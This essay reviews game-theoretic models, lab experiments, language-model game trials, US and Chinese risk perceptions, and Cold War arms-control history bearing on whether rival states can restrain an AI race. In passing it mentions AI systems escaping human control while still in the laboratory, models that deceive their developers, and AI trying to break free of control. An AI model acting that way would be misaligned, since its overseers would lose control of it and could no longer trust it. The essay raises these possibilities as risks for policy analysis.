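One of Tan's remedies is a penalty that only the leader pays, which therefore does not cancel out. Before deploying, the leader would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the penalty must be 2*D*, or 200 in the example, for the leader to wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two players combined. He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

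The deposit could be smaller than he suggests. His formula applies the penalty only if the AGI fails, but under the scheme he describes, the leader loses the deposit after any uncertified deployment. A certain loss of 40 would deter the leader as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 200. Between states, the harder problem is finding someone who could hold the money and refuse to give it back.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets a quarter of the AGI's value, the players deploy at 20 instead of 10. A share of about 42 per cent raises this to 60, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players combined, and with an equal split neither has a reason to hurry. A worse disaster requires a more equal split, with a share of about 49 per cent if *D* is 1,000. As with windfall clauses, a state could break such a promise after winning.

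Tan thinks that monitoring would calm the early part of a race, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind can take its time. Near the end, monitoring might intensify the race, because a laggard that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

Tan expects a limited AI accident, often called a "warning shot", to do little to persuade rivals to cooperate, though some people hope it would. It would raise the players' estimates of *D*, which cancels out, and would make a player that trusts its own precautions hurry more. In his view it would help only if it led to penalties or prize-sharing. This seems too pessimistic even on his own assumptions, because an accident might also convince both players that their systems are less likely to work. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.4,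 they would deploy at a value of 20 instead of 10.

### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two AI firms would voluntarily slow down, as several AI executives proposed in 2026. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

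Racing means always developing at full speed. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g* and pausing if the technology gets somewhat ahead of the threshold. A firm that falls behind its rival may catch up at full speed.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The effective hazard summarises the danger of racing as a constant rate of disaster, the rate at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing rate.

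Racing is the only stable pattern if the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Between that cutoff and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Above the higher cutoff, only pacing is stable of the two.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the firms start level, racing multiplies their profits by 2.7 in that time and pacing multiplies them by 1.65. At a constant hazard of 0.5, racing firms have a 61 per cent chance of surviving one unit of time, and 61 per cent of 2.7 is 1.65, so racing and pacing are equally good. Below 0.5, both firms do better by racing, so they aren't trapped in a race.

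When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in an assurance game. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. For two level firms, the future is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But if a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, it gets 0.345 by racing at once and 0.340 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing. The short period of added safety is worth less to the leader than the lead it gives up.

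Above 1, a firm with a lead does better to slow down for a while, even if its rival never does. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so the leader can remove it until the rival catches up. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.75, for example, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5.

A race that has already run far ahead of safety is harder to stop because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and the firms give up growth while they wait. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, the model's formulas imply that two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. They will wait up to 0.34 units if the hazard is 5, but only 0.23 if it is 20. More danger makes the firms willing to wait longer up to a point, but they have less reason to pause if they probably won't survive the wait.

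Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A rival's progress may hurt a state almost as much as its own progress helps. If β rises to 1.9 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the upper one stays at 1. Intense rivalry would make pacing possible at a much lower level of danger, because racing together gains neither side much. But racing would remain just as stable, so trust would matter over a wider range of danger levels. This assumes that a lead brings steady benefits and never lets one state dominate the other permanently.

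### How quickly would a rival notice?

Pacing depends on each firm being able to react if the other speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which new systems stay secret for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that secretly starts racing can use this monitoring lag to build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, and its rival can't erase the lead by racing in reply.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and at or above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. In between, there is a longest lag that pacing can survive. The formulas give these limits for the same example if the hazard is constant above the threshold:

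| Hazard | Longest lag, in units of time |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The less the rivals fear the disaster, the faster they have to detect cheating. An outside evaluator working inside each firm could speed up detection by reporting on systems before deployment. Governments would probably find it harder to let a rival's evaluators in. The model also assumes that a system is harmless until its owner deploys it. That assumption is doubtful when the danger is loss of control, because a system could escape human direction while still in the laboratory.

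In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes only from developing the technology further, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to go on alone. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, racing for ever can become rational for both, which makes disaster certain.

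The outcome depends on trust as well as speed of detection. In another version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster.

A modest improvement in monitoring could then be worse than none, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Both firms can stop early again only when detection becomes even faster.

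### Why the models disagree

Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. The danger cancels out completely only if that is certain. The rival might hold back too, in which case both get 0. In the earlier example with *D* at 100, a player deploys at a value of 10 if its rival is certain to deploy, at 12.5 if the chance is 90 per cent, and at 22.5 if it is 50 per cent. If *D* is 1,000, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back raises the required value from 10 to 35.

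Tan defends the assumption by saying that he describes a race in progress. He says that Abraham and colleagues, who find that a large enough disaster can sustain restraint, describe the choice before a race begins. But a rival that is racing now might still stop if it saw its opponent stop, as the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can.

The models also differ on what a pause achieves. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer with time, but Tan compares leading and following at the same moment, so the extra safety from waiting doesn't affect the decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses gives safety time to catch up. A firm level with a rival that never slows gets no such benefit, because the rival's progress keeps the danger just as high. In that case the two models give the same result, since slowing down would cost the firm profits without making anyone safer.

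In Tan's model the prize is close to all or nothing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's a firm that falls slightly behind earns slightly less and can recover. This difference helps explain why Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down, but not why the danger cancels out in Tan's model. *D* drops out of his comparison whatever share of the prize the follower gets, and the share only affects how tempting it is to go first.

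Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem more realistic when progress is gradual and governments can watch and respond to each other. Tan's fit better if both governments believe that the next deployment will decide the race. Fear of disaster could therefore restrain two states for years and then stop restraining them just when the danger is greatest.

### Waiting to learn

A state may have intermediate options besides deploying everything or nothing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, each state can deploy the most capable version of a technology that it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Waiting gives it a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk. The paper assumes that a disaster is always worse than losing.

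A worse disaster again has the same effect as lower enmity, and if enmity is low enough, both states can wait until the technology is safe. Waiting can be worthwhile because the rival may wait too, and either side may master the technology before anyone has an accident. But a state that fears its rival will be reckless also has a reason to deploy early, like Tan's self-appointed saviour.

As in the earlier example of shared safety methods, partial progress on safety can remove the fear that was holding states back. In one of the draft's numerical examples, a leader and a laggard have fairly low enmity. If deploying the most capable version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, both can hold back, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most capable version. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent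 could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. These figures describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states might do worse.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes that the laggard stop trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the strategic situation, in return for some of the leader's other discoveries. The leader would share older knowledge each time it learned something new, which would keep the gap constant. If either side broke the deal, the race would resume. The leader would be sure of winning, and the laggard would get useful technology without paying for the research. Both would suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them would be experimenting.

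When the stakes are high, the deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader three discoveries ahead sees no need to share, so both accept the deal only when the gap is two. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, they don't agree at any gap, because the leader no longer fears the race enough to give anything away. The fear of losing that drives the race can therefore also make the leader willing to share to prevent it.

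Sharing knowledge with the laggard can stop a race when paying it money would fail. A laggard that takes money to stop its research falls further behind, until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

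The deal can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. If accidents are likely or harmful enough, cheating isn't worthwhile for the laggard, because an accident would both harm it and reveal the secret research. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share knowledge on a fixed schedule.

Stafford and Trager cite the NPT's promise of civil nuclear technology as a precedent. They acknowledge evidence that civil nuclear help may make a weapons programme more likely, although joining the treaty seems to make one less likely. The comparison is also too favourable to their proposal because, by 1968, the nuclear states already had the bomb and others knew roughly what living with nuclear-armed states meant. A state that gave up on transformative AI would have to let its rival develop it first without knowing what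 the rival would do afterwards.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before one of three competing AI companies will accept it. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. Under a common rule for all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 per cent would justify a month's delay, because it offsets the loss from waiting. A company in the race demands about 8.25 per cent: 0.25 for waiting, 0.5 because it ignores the harm to the other two, and 7.5 because delay hurts its chance of winning the commercial prize.

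This supports Tan's emphasis on sharing the prize, but the 7.5 is only what remains after accounting for the other two motives, in a scenario that assumes a particular speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 25 per cent, a company demands a reduction of only 1.7 per cent, and the prize accounts for 44 per cent rather than 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common limit.

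Publishing every discovery immediately would remove the competition, because no company could get ahead. In the model, all three would then slow to the pace of the common limit. Rival states would be very unlikely to agree to publish everything. Stafford and Trager's deal requires less sharing, since the leader keeps its newest work to itself.

Gan also calculates what happens if one company slows to that pace alone. Its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent under a common limit. However, in Gan's model each company chooses a fixed share for the whole race, so none can promise to slow down if the others do and speed up again if they don't.

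## What if the danger is uncertain or the rivals disagree about it?

Most models of technology races assume that both rivals know how large the danger is. Real governments have to estimate it, and their estimates may differ. Laboratory experiments suggest that some kinds of uncertainty hardly affect cooperation, while others ruin it.

### Disaster games

*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski and colleagues, 2008) reports an early experiment of this kind. Students in groups of six each started with €40 and chose in each of ten rounds whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. They kept whatever they had not paid in if the fund reached €120, but risked losing it all if the fund fell short. That risk was 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group, as *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate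 change mitigation* recounts. Of the ten groups at each risk level, five reached the target at 90 per cent, one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

At a 10 per cent risk of loss, missing the target made financial sense, because a student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20, while a student in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36. At 50 per cent, the two amounts were equal. At 90 per cent, paying nothing left an expected €4, yet half the groups still missed the target. A greater danger made cooperation more common, but students often relied too much on each other to pay, even when everyone stood to gain from reaching the target.

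Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested which kind of uncertainty harms cooperation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

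| What the students knew | Chips pledged per group | Chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

If the threshold is known, a student who leaves his group of ten one chip short saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5-cent bonus, so he won't pay €1 for the chip, even though it is worth €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't change this calculation, because the average loss is still €15.

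Pledges also became less reliable when the threshold was uncertain. When the students knew both the threshold and the loss, 2 per cent bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 82 per cent when only the threshold was uncertain. The two groups that failed with a known threshold each failed because one student gave far less than promised.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperate when the range of possible tipping points is narrow and fail to when it is wide, with a sharp change in between. With the payoffs above, the change should come at a range of about 16 chips, where contributing a €1 chip lowers the expected loss by almost €1.

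For AI, the threshold may be harder to know than the severity of the harm. People can agree that losing control of a superintelligent system would be terrible without knowing how capable a system has to be before its developers can no longer correct it. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can pace themselves because they know where the safety threshold is. If they didn't, each could reason that one more step would probably make no difference, and it would usually be right. Two rival states should find it easier to cooperate than ten students would, because each state bears more of the harm it causes.

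Governments could agree on their own limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one AI system. But each would know that slightly exceeding the limit would not be certain to cause disaster, so somebody would have to enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives rather than relying on fear of the disaster. For instance, the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer restricts trade with countries that stay out, which gives a country a reason to join even if it doubts the danger.

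### People and language models in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave 340 people recruited online a choice between speed and safety. They played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

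Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had planned only the comparison between 60 and 90 in advance, and it showed no effect. One reason may be that choosing Unsafe occasionally carried little risk in every version. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player could win a nine-round race with a single Unsafe choice, at a 10 per cent risk of a setback even in the most dangerous version.

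The opponent's last move mattered more. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so roughly doubled. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because being behind had a statistically significant effect in one version of the analysis but not in another. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed. A setback in this game also hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people hold back to avoid a disaster that would strike both sides.

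Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the rate of choosing Unsafe was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average of 56, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83. These averages do not show how differently the models and people responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90, while individual human players' rates covered nearly the whole range at every level of risk.

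Such results are a poor guide to what governments would do, or even to what the models would do in a slightly different setting. Telling a model that its company's executive liked or disliked risk changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The researchers also tested whether a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. This shows that a model can make plausible moves in a game it isn't following, though it doesn't show that the seven newer models were equally confused.

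The experiments with people have a different weakness, which is that losing €15 matters far less to a student than losing a country would to a president. Higher stakes could make leaders more careful about the disaster or more eager for the prize, and we can't tell which from the experiments. Unlike the students, governments also have spies, years in which to retaliate, and armies and companies to answer to. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes cooperation harder than about how often governments will cooperate. In Magdeburg, the students who knew the threshold and those who didn't came from the same university and played for the same money, so the missing information almost certainly caused the difference in their results.

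The students had one advantage that governments lack. The experimenters told them the odds, and everyone believed them.

### One sceptic is enough

Take the earlier race in which racing gains a state 1 but may cause a disaster that costs each state 20, with the same chance whether one state races or both do. Suppose that one government, the believer, puts this chance at 0.1, and the other, the sceptic, puts it at 0.02. They agree about everything else. Each sees its own payoffs as follows:

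| | Both restrained | Racing alone | Restrained alone | Both racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Sceptic | 3 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The believer would hold back if its rival did. But the sceptic does better by racing whether the believer holds back (3.6 instead of 3) or races (0.6 instead of −0.4). The believer can work this out, so it races too, because it then gets −1 instead of −2. Neither government is hostile or greedy. If both had put the chance at 0.1, they could have trusted each other to hold back.

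If a second racer adds to the danger, a state that believes in the danger may be better off holding back even while its sceptical rival races. It then bears the risk without any share of the prize.

Warnings help only if they change the sceptic's estimate enough. The sceptic stops wanting to race alone once it puts the chance of disaster above 0.05. A report that moved its estimate from 0.02 to 0.04 would have doubled its fear and changed nothing it did. Nor is it enough for the sceptic to accept that the believer is truly afraid. It would then know why the believer wanted restraint, but would still think the believer was wrong. (It may also suspect that the fear is a pretence.)

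Two governments that both put the chance of disaster at 0.1 may still race if each thinks the other is probably a sceptic. A government that believes in the danger but is unsure of its rival holds back only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Warnings can help in this case, because each government only has to learn what the other already believes.

Some experimental evidence supports this difference. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players in a disaster game could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This had no effect on the determined free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group was falling short. The free riders were selfish rather than sceptical, so the parallel is loose.

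The sceptic in the table would still gain from an agreement that both sides could check. It gets 3 from mutual restraint and only 0.6 from mutual racing, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the believer could detect a breach quickly and race in response, the sceptic would gain little by cheating. The believer could also pay the sceptic to hold back, and any payment worth more than 0.6 would be enough. Disagreement about the danger therefore does more harm to voluntary restraint than to an agreement with inspections.

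A sceptic's view of the prize also matters, because cooperation is hardest with a government that believes in the prize but not in the danger. A government that doubts superintelligence is near may expect little danger from racing but also little benefit. If it valued racing at only 0.3 more than restraint, instead of 1, racing alone would give it 2.9, and it would hold back as long as its rival did.

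### What Americans and Chinese say they fear

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a disaster would be equally bad for both states. The evidence from the United States and China doesn't show whether their governments' estimates of how bad it would be are that close, but it shows that people within each country disagree.

Chinese officials now openly mention the risk of losing control of AI. At the 2026 World AI Forum, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence and has good reason to pick the most encouraging statements. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator issued in September 2025, is more detailed.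 China Daily (2025) reported that the framework doesn't rule out AI becoming self-aware and trying to break free of human control. The framework proposes "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.

The framework isn't binding, and loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that it is addressed mainly to Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies, which makes it better evidence of what officials think than a speech to foreigners would be. But they find that China gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both its statements and its actions. Its binding rules on AI have so far mostly covered politically sensitive content.

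Some prominent Chinese scientists go further than the government in warning about AI. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist, as warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In February 2026, China Daily published an interview with him, *Superintelligence development* (2026), under a headline ending "Better slow than sorry". State media evidently allow this view, but it is not necessarily government policy.

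Belief in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, may be a minority view in China. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers who knew the Chinese AI community described widespread doubt about the idea. A Chinese professor said that people on the social network Weibo thought it was years away, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Such sceptics would doubt the prize from advanced AI as well as the danger. But the interviews were few, and not all Chinese companies fit the professor's description. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

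*Winning the Race*, the AI action plan the White House published in July 2025, acknowledges that developers understand the inner workings of advanced AI poorly and calls for research on controlling it. The plan treats this poor understanding mainly as an obstacle to using AI where lives are at stake, as in defence, and says little about systems escaping human control. On paper, the Chinese framework describes that danger more directly.

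AI researchers disagree about the danger, though many take it seriously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an international survey in which roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. The paper's own survey found that the experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Learning about the subject might make them more worried, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about it. Other dangers compete for attention. The 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations named disruption of the labour market, democratic backsliding and AI companies' power over their regulators among their top concerns.

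The two publics look further apart. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in the magazine Asterisk, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. A few years ago, students at elite Chinese universities ranked AI last among possible threats to humanity's existence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports a US poll in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported its result.

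These polls asked different questions, and a person could easily think both that AI is mostly useful and that superintelligence should wait. Asterisk also warns against taking Chinese enthusiasm at face value. People who remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s may hurry to learn about AI because they fear being left behind. Censors have made pessimism harder to see by removing online posts about crashes involving self-driving cars.

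### The same words for different dangers

Even where both governments say they fear losing control of AI, they may mean different things. The Chinese framework uses "loss of control" for systems that escape human direction, but also for knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons that might reach terrorists through AI. In the second case, the danger comes from a person using an AI that does what it is asked.

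Sheehan and Singer add that losing control of AI has a political meaning for the Chinese Communist Party, because AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. Beijing would see a chatbot that criticises the party as a serious failure, but the chatbot would not harm the United States, and some Americans would welcome it. This fear gives China a reason to filter its systems' output, which it can do without slowing AI development or asking anything of Washington.

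The meanings overlap in practice. A system that nobody can shut down would alarm both governments, so both could accept a rule requiring a shutdown switch. They might agree less readily on a test of whether a model deceives its own developers. A model could pass every Chinese check on political content and still fail that test. If American negotiators took Chinese statements about control as proof that Beijing shared their estimate of the risk of disaster, they could mistakenly expect restraint from a government worried mostly about something else.

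## Why are safety appeals suspected of being ploys?

A government may also doubt that its rival is worried at all. A safety appeal is a call for a rival to slow down, share information or accept limits because of a shared danger. A state can make one with little more than a speech, and it usually gains if the other side agrees.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

Suppose a leader's technology stands at 10 and a laggard's at 8. Each gains 2 a year, so the laggard is a year behind. Their positions two years later depend on the kind of restraint they choose.

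| Restraint | Leader after two years | Laggard after two years | Laggard's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 12 | One year behind |
| Both stop now | 10 | 8 | Behind for good |
| Both halve their speed | 12 | 10 | Two years behind |
| Neither may go above 12 | 12 | 12 | Level |
| Only the leader stops | 10 | 12 | Ahead |

Even halving both states' speeds favours the leader, because the laggard then needs twice as long to reach the leader's present position. A common ceiling favours the laggard, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait. Almost any specific proposal therefore helps one side more, and the other side will notice. An appeal to safety is also not a costly signal, since a state that fears the danger and a state that only wants to win would both like their rival to slow down.

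A frightened government will tend to propose the safety measures that suit it best, perhaps without realizing it. A self-serving appeal is therefore weak evidence that the fear is feigned.

### The same plan from a different author

People may distrust a proposal before they have worked out whom it favours. In 1986 the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues at Stanford asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan to halve both superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons, with further cuts to follow. The plan was Gorbachev's, but the researchers told some people it was President Reagan's and others that it came from unnamed strategy analysts. Ninety per cent of those who thought the plan was Reagan's judged it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80 per cent of those who thought it was the analysts' and 44 per cent of those who thought it was Gorbachev's. Ross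 called this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent has made it.

Someone who knows little about missiles can reasonably take Gorbachev's support for an arms control plan as a sign that it suits the Soviet Union. But that is a reason to oppose the plan only to the extent that a Soviet gain is an American loss. If the plan makes accidental war less likely, both countries gain.

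Another of the group's studies involved a campus dispute rather than a foreign enemy. Stanford students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and the researchers described two compromises. The university could immediately sell its shares in firms that dealt with the South African police or army, or it could promise to sell everything in two years if apartheid had not eased enough. Of the students told that the university was about to choose the two-year deadline, 85 per cent rated the immediate sale as the bigger concession. Only 40 per cent did when told that it was about to choose the immediate sale, and 69 per cent did when neither was on offer. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so offering a plan must have made it look worse.

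Officials know more about the proposals than pedestrians and students do, but they can be just as hard to persuade. In 1962 the political scientist Ole Holsti published a study of 434 public statements by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti coded some 3,500 of Dulles's remarks about the Soviet Union. When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, but his opinion of its character hardly changed. He attributed the Soviet troop cuts of 1956 to economic weakness, and said he would rather have the soldiers on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

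Dulles may have been right about the troop cuts, since Khrushchev did want to save money and rely more on missiles. Dulles probably also meant some of his public remarks to keep allies from relaxing. But he took hostile acts as proof of hostility and friendly acts as proof of weakness, so Soviet leaders could do little to change his mind. Someone who reasons this way will assume that a rival who appeals to safety wants a pause only because it is losing, and will respond with more pressure.

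### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations and told the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous part of the industry, from uranium mines to reactors. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

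Much of this was sincere. The United States was offering to give up a weapon that nobody else had. The plan drew on a report written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who feared an arms race and thought the American monopoly would be brief.

The order of the steps was also very convenient for the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors, hand over its uranium and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. In July, President Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. That month, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

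The Soviet reply was just as convenient for Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and work out controls separately. Only the United States had any stocks. Stalin had meanwhile ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and probably no American terms would have stopped it. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

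In the table's terms, the United States was asking the laggard to stop first, and the Soviet Union was asking the leader to stop first. Each correctly saw how its rival's plan would help the rival. But a country could benefit from its own plan and still fear an arms race, as some of the Americans plainly did.

### Brezhnev's draft treaty

The Soviet Union made such an appeal in 1972, when Brezhnev gave Henry Kissinger a draft agreement in which the two superpowers would renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger called it "a dangerous Soviet maneuver" in his memoirs. NATO had fewer conventional forces in Europe than the Soviet bloc, so it relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Giving up that threat would have alarmed America's allies and made China suspect that the superpowers were joining forces against it.

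Kissinger was right about the effect of the draft, but Brezhnev also seems to have been truly afraid of nuclear war. A Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, later described an exercise in 1972 in which Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked his defence minister several times whether the launch was safe. (Danilevich told the story some twenty years later, so the details may have improved.)

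With help from a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, Kissinger spent more than a year turning the draft into something he called "180 degrees removed" from Brezhnev's intention. In the version that Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 22 June 1973, each side promised to avoid threats or force, against the other or anyone else, where these might endanger peace, and to consult urgently if nuclear war seemed possible. Kissinger thought the agreement was only "marginally useful", but one use he saw for it was as a legal basis for opposing a Soviet attack on China.

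He found another use for the agreement in October, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Brezhnev suggested that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle East on its own. The United States put its forces on alert. Although it had suspected the agreement was a trap, it became the first to use the text against the other side, warning in a reply sent in Nixon's name that such a move would be a violation.

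### Nuclear winter

In late 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight after a nuclear war. In their main scenario, temperatures in the middle of continents fell far below freezing for months. Sagan argued that 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause this "nuclear winter", and that both superpowers should cut their arsenals below that level.

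Critics had reasons to be suspicious. Sagan already opposed the American arms build-up, and he described the nuclear winter findings in a popular magazine nearly two months before the scientific paper appeared. The Soviet government eagerly publicised the theory while trying to stop the United States from putting new missiles in western Europe. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, later claimed that the KGB had started the idea. No known documents support him, and the American group's method came from work on volcanoes and on dust storms on Mars.

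The Pentagon, too, used the predicted climate effects of smoke from a nuclear war to support the policy it already had. In 1985 it told Congress that these effects might be real but were very uncertain, and that they strengthened the case for missile defence and new American weapons.

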